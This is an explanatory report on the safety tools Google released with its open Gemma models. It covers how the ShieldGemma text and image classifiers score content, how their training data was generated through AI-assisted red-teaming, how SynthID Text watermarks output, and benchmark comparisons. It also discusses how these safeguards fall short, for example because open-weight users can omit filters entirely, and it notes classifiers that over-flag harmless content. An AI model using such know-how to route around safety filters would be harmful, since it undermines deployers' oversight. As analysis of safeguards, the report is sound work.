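# ShieldGemma, SynthID Text and the safety tools Google released with Gemma

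## What safety tools did Google release with Gemma, and why does an open model need them?

Gemma is a family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes for anyone to download. The first two models came out in February 2024, and the current generation, Gemma 4, came out in April 2026. Google keeps its flagship Gemini models on its own servers, and people use them over the internet. Gemma users get the model itself, a file of numbers that they can run on a rented server, a laptop or, for the smallest versions, a phone. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that the family had passed one billion downloads by August 2026.

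Google has also released free safety tools to go with the Gemma models. ShieldGemma is a set of safety classifiers, which are models that score whether a text or an image breaks a written rule. SynthID Text adds a statistical watermark to generated text so that software can recognise the text later. Both are part of the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance and software for deployers, the people and organisations that run a model or build a product on it. Deployers have to turn the tools on themselves.

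### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 of them, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Software cuts the prompt into tokens and feeds them to the model, which computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

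p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the deployer chooses: a low value concentrates the probability on the leading candidates, and a high value spreads it out. After the words "Tomorrow the weather will be", the result might be 40% for "sunny", 25% for "cloudy", 15% for "cold" and a thin scatter over everything else. The software draws one token at random in these proportions, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, and so on until a special token marks the end of the answer. (One recent member of the family is an exception. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, in *DiffusionGemma*, describe, generates whole blocks of text at once.)

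The model calculates the scores using internal numbers called parameters, or weights. Gemma 4 comes in sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. Training sets the weights, and answering a prompt does not change them.

The model's weights only turn tokens into scores. Ordinary software around them receives the prompt, draws the next token and displays the answer. Safety filters and SynthID Text, which changes how the software draws tokens, are both part of that software, so whoever runs it can add them or just as easily leave them out.

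### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A hosted model is one that its developer runs on its own servers, while others reach it through an app or an API (a connection through which one program calls another). Every prompt and every answer passes through machines that the developer controls. This makes possible a group of deployment safeguards, meaning protections that work while the model is in use:

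- The host can filter every request. It can run a classifier on the prompt before the model receives it and on the answer before the user does. In Google's *Safety best practices*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, the company describes built-in content filtering and safety scores for which customers can set their own thresholds.
- The host can watch for misuse. A single question about a chemical may be innocent where fifty questions from one customer over a week are not, and only someone with the logs can tell the difference.
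- The host can close an account, or limit what a suspicious customer may do.
- The host can patch or withdraw the model. When someone discovers a trick that defeats its safety training, the developer can change the filter or replace the model, and every user has the new version from then on.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that others can download the model and run or change it on their own machines. The developer can't control what they do with their copies. It can release an improved version, but nobody has to install it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, because no one can recall them. A copy of the first Gemma, from February 2024, works today exactly as it did then.

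The same model can run on a company's servers or on a user's own machine. Google hosts the two largest Gemma 4 models in Google AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but anyone who runs the same weights on a private workstation is their own host.

Google has also loosened its legal control over Gemma. To get the first Gemma from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, users had to accept Google's own usage licence, according to the download notice on Google's *Gemma Model Card*. A licence cannot technically prevent misuse, but it gives the publisher grounds to object. Gemma 4 comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rules about what people may use the model for. In the launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google promises developers "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". That control is attractive to a hospital or ministry that cannot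 send its data to an outside server, but it also means that Google's safeguards stop at the download.

The publisher of an open model has to do most of its safety work before release. Google's Gemma team filtered the training data for Gemma 4 and trained the model to follow Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The team then tested the models without safety filters and found few policy violations at any model size. Testing without filters is right for an open model because many copies will run that way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys what developers of open-weight models report. The techniques it looks for are also up to the publisher: safe data curation, training that resists tampering, tests of tampering, staged deployment and ways to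 trace a model's provenance.

The Gemma team also writes that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", without describing how. A publisher can track public information such as download counts, the modified versions that people upload and news of abuse, but it cannot see what someone types into a copy on their own laptop. Only the deployer can filter prompts or watch for misuse there, and Google's toolkit is meant to help deployers do this.

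### The releases from 2024 to 2026

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 21 February 2024, according to its *Gemma releases*. The model card, which describes the model and its limits, listed the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit first among its resources. At this stage the toolkit was mainly instruction. An early version of its overview page, by Peran, Meier-Hellstern and colleagues, offered guidance on writing safety policies, tuning a model to follow them and evaluating the result. It also offered a program for inspecting a model's behaviour and a method for building a classifier from a small number of examples. The toolkit covered only English text. Deployers who wanted to run a safety classifier alongside Gemma could use one of Google's cloud services or train their own using the toolkit's method.

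Google followed with ShieldGemma, a ready-made classifier with open weights, on 31 July 2024. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma 2, which Google had launched that June. ShieldGemma scores prompts and answers for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's policies for Gemma itself cover the same four categories, plus child abuse material. The smallest model is for checking conversations as they happen, and the larger two are for work where a delay matters less. Google also announced Gemma Scope, a tool for researching the inner workings of Gemma 2, in the same post.

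On 23 October 2024 Google made SynthID Text open source. Mullins (2024), in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, presented the toolkit's new features as suitable for any large language model, not only Google's. SynthID Text's watermark suits this broad use because it acts on sampling, which nearly all language models use.

ShieldGemma 2 came out on 12 March 2025, the same day as Gemma 3. It is a single 4-billion-parameter model that checks photographs and generated images for sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence. Despite its number, it does not replace the first ShieldGemma. Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025), in *Safer and Multimodal*, recommended using it to filter images going into a model that accepts them or coming out of a model that generates them. They also hoped to explore smaller sizes and more areas of harm "in the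 near future".

### Which tools accompany Gemma 4

Google launched Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to its open-source blog post *Gemma 4* (2026). It did not release a new ShieldGemma with the model, and the main launch announcement mentions neither ShieldGemma nor the toolkit. The July technical report recommends a "system-level approach" to safety, in which the deployer adds protections suited to the product, and refers developers to the toolkit for guidelines on misuse. Its safety section does not name ShieldGemma.

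ShieldGemma remains available. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still offered the text classifiers built on Gemma 2 and the image classifier built on Gemma 3. In late October, the menu beside Google's developer documentation pages, such as *EmbeddingGemma*, linked to model cards for only those two versions of ShieldGemma. The menu still linked to the toolkit under the heading "Build responsibly".

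Google has since released other models in the Gemma family. Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, announced a second version of Google's search and retrieval model in October, and Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reported in December on a new biology model that Google DeepMind had built on Gemma 4. But the text classifier that Google offers to users of its 2026 models dates from July 2024.

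A deployer can still put the 2024 ShieldGemma in front of Gemma 4, or a competitor's model, because a classifier is a separate model that scores whatever text it receives. But ShieldGemma handles only text and still images, while all Gemma 4 models accept video and three of the five sizes accept sound. A deployer would first have to transcribe the speech and cut the video into frames. Size is also a difficulty on a phone that runs the 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4, because even the smallest ShieldGemma is roughly as large as the model it is there to check.

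Google's descriptions of the tools all assume a deployer who wants the product to be safe. According to Google's documentation page *ShieldGemma*, the tool is meant to "help evaluate and prevent generative AI applications from violating safety policies". Mullins offers SynthID Text to developers for marking text "generated by your GenAI product". Nanda and colleagues address "developers and researchers", and Kurniawan and colleagues write that responsible deployment "relies on a whole community effort". But someone who downloads Gemma to produce harassment has no reason to install a harassment filter.

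### How tests score a classifier or a watermark detector

ShieldGemma gives each item a score between 0 and 1. The deployer picks a threshold and treats everything above it as a violation. Suppose a deployer tests a classifier on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 really do break the policy, and gets these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
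| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. It stays low if either number is low, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by flagging everything.

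All four numbers apply to a single threshold. If the deployer raises it, the classifier usually flags fewer harmless prompts but misses more violations. To avoid choosing a threshold, a tester can vary it across its full range, plot precision against recall at each setting, and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (AU-PRC). A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of violations in the test set, which is 0.10 in this example. AU-PRC figures from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

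Google's main claim in *ShieldGemma* (2024) is a 10.8% gain in AU-PRC over Meta's Llama Guard classifier on public benchmarks. The paper also reports "optimal F1", the F1 at the threshold that works best on the test data. Deployers seldom do quite as well, because they have to set the threshold before they know the right answers for their own traffic.

Precision also depends heavily on how common violations are. In an ordinary product, the share of prompts that break the policy may be closer to 10 in 1,000. At the same threshold, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate at 4.4%, the classifier would then catch 8 violations and flag 44 harmless prompts, so its precision would fall from 67% to 15%. The same arithmetic applies to a watermark detector, where a false positive is a human-written text that the detector attributes to a machine. If most of the texts examined are human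 work, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong accusations than right ones.

However well they score, ShieldGemma, SynthID Text and the rest of the toolkit help only if deployers run them. Whether the tools can replace a host's safeguards is therefore a separate question from whether the people who deploy open models actually use them.

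## How do the ShieldGemma models judge text and images?

The ShieldGemma models assess whether a piece of content breaks a given rule. Google made the three text models by further training Gemma 2 models on labelled examples, and it made the image model, ShieldGemma 2, from Gemma 3 in much the same way. The models can still write out a verdict in words, but deployers are meant to use software that reads only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

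### One text, one policy, one score

Take a deployer who wants to check a user's prompt for hate speech before a chatbot receives it. The deployer's software first places the prompt in a template, which *ShieldGemma* prints in full. It has four parts:

1. An opening line tells the model that it is a policy expert who must decide whether a user's prompt violates the safety policies.
2. The user's prompt follows, between markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends.
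3. Then comes a single policy, with a short name such as "No Hate Speech" and a definition.
4. A closing question asks whether the prompt violates that principle. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No" and then go through the reasoning step by step.

The software feeds all this to the model, which computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A chat program would then draw a token and continue, but the classifier's software stops and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so the model never writes the reasoning that the template asks for. Google calls this "scoring mode". It is fast because the model processes the text once and generates nothing. It also gives a graded result, whereas a drawn "Yes" would look the same whether its probability had been 51% or 99%.

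The formula for the score is:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. *T* is a temperature and α is a constant, and the deployer can set both. At T = 1 the exponential cancels the logarithm, so each exp term is simply the token's probability. Say that "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 scattered over other tokens. With α = 0 the score is

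0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.33

and with α = 0.1 it is

(0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.20) = 0.40 / 1.10 = 0.36

So α pulls the score towards 0.5, and the pull is stronger when the two tokens have little combined probability. If "Yes" had 0.03 and "No" had 0.06, most of the probability would lie on tokens that don't answer the question. The score would still be 0.33 with α = 0, but α = 0.1 would raise it to 0.45, which is close to undecided. When α is 0, a higher temperature *T* moves scores closer to 0.5 and a lower one moves them further away. The first example would score 0.41 at *T* = 2 and 0.20 at *T* = 0.5. Changing *T* can't alter which of two texts scores higher as long as α is 0.

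Google used T = 1 and α = 0 for its published results on text. The sample code in Google's *ShieldGemma model card* does an equivalent calculation. It checks the prompt "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" against the harassment policy and gets 0.73, which means that "Yes" was about 2.7 times as probable as "No".

A prompt that scores 0.73 fails if the deployer sets the threshold at 0.5 but passes if it is 0.8. The choice of threshold also depends on the other settings. With a threshold of 0.35, the prompt in the worked example passes when α is 0 and fails when α is 0.1, though the model's output is identical. The score compares the probabilities of two tokens, so 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of such prompts are violations. A deployer who wants to know the error rate at a given threshold has to measure it on labelled examples from the product's own traffic.

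### Policies for prompts and policies for answers

Google reports results for four harm types, and its definitions are more specific than the names suggest:

- Sexually explicit information covers references to sexual acts and other lewd content, but permits medical terms and sex education.
- Hate speech covers attacks on people for a protected attribute, such as race, religion, disability or caste, and language that dehumanises them. It permits positive references to a group.
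- Dangerous content covers harm to oneself or others. The examples are getting or building firearms and explosives, promoting terrorism, and instructions for suicide.
- Harassment covers malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive content that targets another individual. Google's examples include physical threats and, less obviously, the denial of tragic events.

Google also trained the models on labels for violence and obscenity, but the paper gives no separate results for either. Google had not set out to generate examples of them, and the test set contains only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity. ShieldGemma has no separate policy for fraud, malicious code or invasion of privacy.

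Each of the four policies has one wording for prompts and another for answers. A prompt must not "contain or seek generation of" the forbidden content, while the rule for answers is only that the chatbot must not generate it. The difference matters because a prompt can ask for harmful content without containing any. For example, "Give me ten insults about my neighbour's religion" contains no insult, but it breaks the prompt version of the hate speech policy because it asks for them. If the chatbot refuses, its answer doesn't break the policy. An answer can also look harmless without its prompt. A reader would need to see the question to know that "Yes, twice that amount would do it" is alarming. So when the software checks an answer, it includes the user's prompt in the template as context, but the closing question is only about the answer.

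The software also has to check one policy at a time. In the Hugging Face thread *Check for all the policies at once*, the user gaussfer reported that putting every policy into one query did not work. A Google representative replied that the longer text can significantly degrade the model's performance, and advised running the policies in sequence. Separate queries also show the deployer which of the four policies the text broke, which a single "Yes" would not. With separate scores, a deployer can be strict about dangerous content and relaxed about sexual content.

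Checking each policy separately takes more computation. To check one exchange fully, the software runs the classifier eight times, four for the prompt and four for the answer. Google uses the highest score as the overall result, so a harmless text has several chances to cross the threshold. If each of four policies wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, with no overlap, the combined filter would flag 8%.

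Deployers can replace Google's policies with their own, because the policy is just text in the template. But Google warns in the text models' card that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how a policy is worded and may behave unpredictably where the language is ambiguous. Google has published two versions of the hate speech rule. The version in the paper's template lists eight attributes, while the longer one in the model card adds age, veteran status and gender identity, among other things, and includes the exception for positive references. An early version of the card had only the short hate speech rule and, in its sample code, the harassment rule. In *Policy rules definition*, a user named AmenRa asked where to find the rest, and Google then added the full set to the model cards.

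Google's documentation page *ShieldGemma* notes that a deployer with an unusual policy can also fine-tune the model because its weights are open.

### How Google made the training data

Few real conversations with chatbots contain violations, and using them raises privacy problems, so Google's team generated most of its examples.

The team began with a method called AART (AI-assisted red-teaming). They had a language model (Gemini, unless the paper says otherwise) list topics and sub-topics for each of the four harm types, along with kinds of text that people use generative AI to write, such as emails, tweets and FAQs. A model then wrote prompts based on combinations of these. One set of instructions specified hate speech, the topic "chef", the sub-topic "stereotype", a report as the format and the UK as the place. The resulting prompt asked for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs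 are. Most people wouldn't call that hate speech, but the harm type was only meant to guide the writing. Human raters later decided whether each example broke a policy.

This produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 pairs of a prompt and an answer. The team then had one model suggest improvements to batches of examples and another write 20,000 new examples that followed the suggestions. Half of the new examples were meant to add variety and half to be more difficult. Another 14,000 came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants, released by the AI developer Anthropic. The team kept only the first message from half of those conversations, and the first message and its reply from the rest.

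Paying people to label all 134,000 examples would have been wasteful, because many were near-duplicates and many were easy. The team cut them to 15,000 with an algorithm called cluster-margin selection:

1. BERT, an older Google language model, turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the examples by their embeddings.
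3. The first-generation Gemma estimates the probability *p* that an example breaks any of the policies. The margin is |p − 0.5|, so an example at 0.52 has a margin of 0.02 and one at 0.97 has a margin of 0.47.
4. The algorithm prefers examples with small margins, where Gemma was least sure, and takes them from the clusters in turn so that no single topic dominates.

The team also kept 10% of the examples with large margins, in case Gemma was confidently wrong. Three people then rated each of the 15,000 examples, and the majority decided the label. The team used 10,500 examples for training, to match the number used to train Meta's first Llama Guard, and held back 4,500 for testing. The examples are split evenly between prompts and answers.

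In one more step, applied only to the training examples, a language model replaced words that name an identity, such as "Japanese" or "male", with others from the same category and adjusted the grammar. People removed the faulty swaps, and the rest kept the labels of the originals. A classifier trained on both versions should treat an insult to one nationality the same as an insult to another. According to the paper, this reduces unequal treatment, but swapping the group can still change the model's verdict. The paper attributes this to biases that often come from the base model's original training data.

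### Google's results for the text models

The team tested the models on two public benchmarks. The first has 1,680 passages that OpenAI labelled for eight kinds of harm. ShieldGemma has no separate policy for some of these, such as self-harm, so the team replaced Google's definitions in the template with OpenAI's. The passages come from web pages and resemble neither prompts nor answers, and the team entered each one as a chatbot's answer to an empty prompt. The second benchmark, ToxicChat, has about 10,000 prompts, each labelled toxic or not. For these, the team scored each prompt under Google's six policies and used the highest score.

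| Classifier | OpenAI set: F1 | OpenAI set: AU-PRC | ToxicChat: F1 | ToxicChat: AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.887 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.907 | 0.694 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.886 | 0.729 | 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 0.758 | 0.847 | 0.616 | 0.626 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.721 | – | 0.708 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | – | 0.683 | – |

The headline gain of 10.8% over Llama Guard is the average of two differences in AU-PRC for the 9-billion-parameter model. The difference is 0.907 − 0.847 = 0.060 on the OpenAI set and 0.782 − 0.626 = 0.156 on ToxicChat. The mean is 0.108, or 10.8 percentage points, and most of it comes from ToxicChat. The same two classifiers differ by about 7 points in F1.

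Google also claims an average lead of 4.3% over WildGuard, another open classifier. ShieldGemma 9B is 10 points ahead in F1 on the OpenAI set but 1.4 points behind on ToxicChat. WildGuard's score of 0.708 on ToxicChat also beats the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and only the largest ShieldGemma does better. The paper's statement that all of its models outperform all the others is therefore wrong, according to its own table.

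The F1 comparison also slightly favors ShieldGemma, because its reported score is the best it achieves at any threshold. WildGuard gives a verdict without a probability, so it has only one F1 score. Google took the rival classifiers' figures on the public benchmarks from earlier papers, so small differences in set-up could account for a point or two.

A deployer who picks the smallest ShieldGemma model for speed gives up little accuracy, at least on the two benchmarks. The 2-billion-parameter model averages an AU-PRC of 0.833 across them, compared with 0.849 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and it scores slightly higher on the OpenAI set.

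Google also tested the classifiers on the 4,500 examples it had held back. On prompts, ShieldGemma 9B has an F1 of 0.828, against 0.810 for GPT-4, 0.782 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.779 for WildGuard. Every classifier that Google tested on both prompts and answers scored lower on answers, with an F1 of 0.753 for ShieldGemma 9B, 0.713 for GPT-4 and 0.656 for WildGuard.

These figures deserve less weight than the public ones because the test examples resemble ShieldGemma's training examples. The same models wrote both sets, the same algorithm selected them, and they went through the same rating process. ShieldGemma had therefore been trained on similar material, while GPT-4 received only the template. The authors acknowledge that this makes the comparison less favourable to GPT-4. Given that advantage, ShieldGemma's lead of 1.8 points on prompts over a June 2023 version of GPT-4 is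 small.

ShieldGemma's lead is larger at identifying which policy a text breaks. GPT-4 also marked 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment, which counts as an error in this test unless the example carries both labels. But a slur aimed at someone can reasonably be both, and GPT-4 had not learned how Google's raters distinguish the two.

About 41% of the internal test examples break some policy, a far higher share than in an ordinary product's traffic, and the cluster-margin method used to select examples favoured borderline cases. Google's figures are therefore useful for ranking classifiers on the same data, but are a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployer will get. Outside testers have since tried the models on other material.

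### How ShieldGemma 2 judges an image

The image model uses the same procedure and formula. Its input is an image followed by a written instruction that contains one policy. The instruction tells the model to follow the policy's specific language without adding its own interpretation.

ShieldGemma 2 has three built-in policies. The first forbids explicit or graphic sexual acts, including "erotic nudity". The second forbids content that facilitates or encourages real-world harm, and gives the same examples as the text version: weapons, terrorism and suicide. The third forbids shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence, such as excessive gore or the moment of a death. None of the policies covers hate speech or harassment, so a racist cartoon without gore or nudity is allowed.

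Deployers can add policies or overwrite these. The code that Ryan Mullins of Google contributed to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, pairs every image with every policy, so ten images and three policies make thirty queries. Queries about the same image are mostly identical, since they share the picture and the opening of the instruction. Google's technical report on ShieldGemma 2 therefore recommends caching, or storing the model's work on the shared part and reusing it for the next policy.

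The training images were a mix of synthetic and real ones. To make the synthetic images, a program built trees of topics and sub-topics, and similar trees for context, region and artistic style, then combined branches into descriptions. For example, it combined terrorism, weapons, social media, Africa and pointillism into a pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a market in Marrakech. Google's Imagen models turned the descriptions into about 10,000 images per policy. The real images came from WebLI, a Google collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. The team used a text classifier to find images whose captions had a probability above 0.1 of breaking a policy, and drew 120,000 of those at random. This low cut-off lets in many harmless images with suspicious captions, which help teach a classifier what not to flag, but the method will miss harmful images with bland captions.

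Human raters labelled the text examples, but a larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the images. It received the policy and a few worked examples, and split each judgement into smaller questions before giving a verdict. This saved most of the cost of human labels and makes it easy to start on a new policy, but it also trained ShieldGemma 2 to imitate Gemini's judgements under Google's policies, including any consistent mistakes. The correct output was a plain "Yes" or "No" in half of the training examples and a label with a short explanation in the other half. The team included the explanations to improve the model's reasoning about safety.

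The team also made what it calls borderline adversarial data. It generated image descriptions that the first ShieldGemma, a text classifier, misjudged when checked against a much larger rater built on Gemini. Some were harmless descriptions that the classifier flagged, and others were violations that it missed. The team used images made from these descriptions to train ShieldGemma 2 on cases near the boundary of each policy.

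To test whether the borderline data helped, the team trained a second version without it. Including the data raised F1 from 91.3 to 93.7 (out of 100) on dangerous content and from 82.3 to 85.0 on violence, but made no difference on sexual content, where both versions scored 88.6. Most of the improvement was in precision, which rose from 91.8 to 95.6 on dangerous content and from 76.1 to 80.3 on violence, while recall rose by about a point on each. The borderline images therefore mainly helped the model avoid flagging harmless images.

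### Google's results for images

Google's internal test has about 500 generated images per policy. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for ShieldGemma 2, the open image classifier LlavaGuard, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the Gemma 3 model from which Google made ShieldGemma 2. All four models used Google's policies. The "flag everything" column gives the score for a filter that calls every image a violation, calculated from the share of images that are violations.

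| Policy | Share of violations | Flag everything | LlavaGuard | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 39% | 56 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 88.6 |
| Danger | 67% | 80 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 84.2 | 93.7 |
| Violence | 32% | 48 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 80.1 | 85.0 |

ShieldGemma 2 scores highest on all three tests. Its best score, 93.7 for danger, is less remarkable than it looks, because two thirds of the images in that test are violations and a filter that flagged every image would score 80. Gemma 3 scored only 84.2 on the same test.

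The technical report gives an average "PR-AUC" (another name for AU-PRC) of 89.1% for these results, but this is probably a labelling mistake, because 89.1 is exactly the mean of the three F1 scores. The reported leads of 6.8 points over Gemma 3, 12.9 over GPT-4o mini and 14.8 over LlavaGuard are also differences between mean F1 scores.

ShieldGemma 2's lead over GPT-4o mini comes mostly from its results on violence. GPT-4o mini flagged every violent image in the test, but its precision was 40.2%, so about six in ten of the images it flagged were acceptable under Google's policy. ShieldGemma 2 reached a precision of 80.3% and still caught 90.4% of the violations. Google's policy forbids only shocking or gratuitous violence, and a general model may well apply a broader definition. ShieldGemma 2 had trained on thousands of examples of what the policy allows and forbids, from an image generator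 much like the one that made the test images. Google also set the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and for Gemma 3. That seems to matter little, since using the plain "Yes" or "No" instead lowers ShieldGemma 2's score by only 0.8 points.

As an outside check, the team used UnsafeBench, a public set of about 10,000 real and generated images with labels for eleven kinds of unsafe content. The team kept the 603 test images in the categories closest to its own policies and relabelled them according to those policies. Many images lost their "unsafe" label. This left so few violations for danger and violence that, for those two categories, the team reported the share of harmless images that each model correctly did not flag instead of F1.

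Sexual content still had enough violations to calculate an F1 score. ShieldGemma 2 scored 64.2, ahead of GPT-4o mini (57.1), Gemma 3 (50.4) and LlavaGuard (42.1), but 24 points below its score on Google's own images. The drop may come partly from violations being rarer in this set, which lowers precision, and partly from unfamiliar images, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

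For violence, ShieldGemma 2 correctly passed 95.9% of harmless images, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4o mini. But a filter that never flagged anything would score 100% on this measure, and the report doesn't give recall for violence on UnsafeBench. For danger, where it does give recall, ShieldGemma 2 caught every violation, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 each caught 80%. ShieldGemma 2 also wrongly flagged somewhat more harmless images (11.3%, compared with 7.7% and 6.2%). The set contains so few violations that the gap between 80% and 100% could be one or two images.

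### The limits that Google states

"ShieldGemma: Generative AI Content Moderation Based on Gemma" warns that the models may be "overly conservative", meaning too quick to flag a violation. Such a filter makes a chatbot less useful because it withholds acceptable answers. The paper recommends adjusting the threshold for each use. That helps if harmless texts tend to score lower than harmful ones, but no sensible threshold will let through a harmless text that scores 0.9.

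The team generated the training prompts for the text models in English only, and Google offers them as English models. According to the paper, even in English they may miss harm that is implicit in a cultural context, such as an insult that only members of a community would recognise. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* states that the team also generated the synthetic images in English only.

Google strongly advises against chatting with ShieldGemma. The text models can respond to any input, but they have had no additional safety training for conversation and may produce unethical or unsafe content if a deployer mistakenly lets users talk to them.

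ShieldGemma 2 will score an image against any policy a deployer writes, but Google trained it on only three, and the technical report leaves wider coverage to future work.

ShieldGemma 2 has two further limits with images that depend on words. A sentence written across a harmless photograph can turn it into a threat or an incitement, and the authors say that judging such combinations is beyond the model's scope. The model also takes only one image at a time and can't follow a conversation that alternates between pictures and messages. A chatbot that accepts both therefore needs two classifiers, one for the words and one for the pictures, and neither checks what the words and the picture mean together.

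## How well does ShieldGemma work when others test it?

In tests outside Google, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma does well on benchmarks that resemble its own policies and trails newer open classifiers on most others. The 2-billion-parameter model, which Google suggests for checking conversations as they happen, usually does far worse than in Google's tests. Many of the testers were introducing a rival classifier, and several scored ShieldGemma on kinds of harm that its policies don't mention.

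Most testers follow Google's basic procedure. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used the 9B model to check chatbot answers against each harm type separately, kept the highest score and counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe. *AERIC* (2026) also kept the highest score, out of four. Taking the highest score is fair to ShieldGemma because Google does the same. The 0.5 threshold is more debatable because Google reported F1 at the best threshold for each test.

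### What a threshold of 0.5 does to the scores

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen classifiers, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on six public benchmarks, three of prompts and three of chatbot answers. They report both the AU-PRC and the F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for each classifier. Readers can use the two numbers to distinguish a classifier that confuses harmful and harmless texts from one that ranks them well but has its scores in the wrong range.

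The 2B ShieldGemma sometimes ranks most harmful text above harmless text but gives most of the harmful text scores below 0.5. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers, its AU-PRC is 90.9 out of 100, slightly better than the 9B model's 88.4. But its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is only 26.2, against 62.7 for the 9B model. If it raised no false alarms, that F1 would mean it caught about 15% of the harmful answers. A lower threshold would catch many of the answers it misses.

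Lek and colleagues reasonably defend the fixed threshold by arguing that deployers often don't know how common violations are in their traffic, and so can't tune it. An F1 score at 0.5 understates how well the 2B model can distinguish violations, but it is a fair guide for someone who leaves the threshold at 0.5.

The threshold doesn't explain everything, though. The table sets Google's AU-PRC on two benchmarks beside the results from Lek and colleagues.

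| Model | Benchmark | AU-PRC, Google | AU-PRC, Lek and colleagues | F1 at 0.5, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | OpenAI set | 88.7 | 61.3 | 16.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | ToxicChat | 77.8 | 59.7 | 17.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | OpenAI set | 90.7 | 88.7 | 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | ToxicChat | 78.2 | 80.0 | 68.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | OpenAI set | 88.6 | 69.1 | 50.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | ToxicChat | 81.1 | 63.7 | 30.2 |

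The 9B model comes within about two points of Google's figures on both benchmarks. The other two sizes fall 17 to 27 points short, and the choice of threshold can't explain the gap because AU-PRC doesn't depend on it. Google's use of OpenAI's definitions of harm could account for some of the difference on the OpenAI set, but not on ToxicChat. Lek and colleagues used each model's official template and recommended settings. In their account of the set-up, they don't name the policies they supplied, and it isn't clear why only the 9B model came close to Google's figures. Still, a deployer who picks the 2B model for speed shouldn't rely on Google's finding that it is nearly as accurate as the larger ones.

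The table below compares ShieldGemma's average results across all six benchmarks with those of its rivals. The last column gives results on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Classifier | AU-PRC | F1 at 0.5 | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 35.3 | 97.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.7 | 74.6 | 89.8% |
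| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8 | 35.7 | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 87.3 | 78.1 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 84.1 | 75.8 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (Alibaba) | 92.7 | 80.0 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 94.1 | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (the testers' own) | 92.7 | 84.9 | 87.9% |

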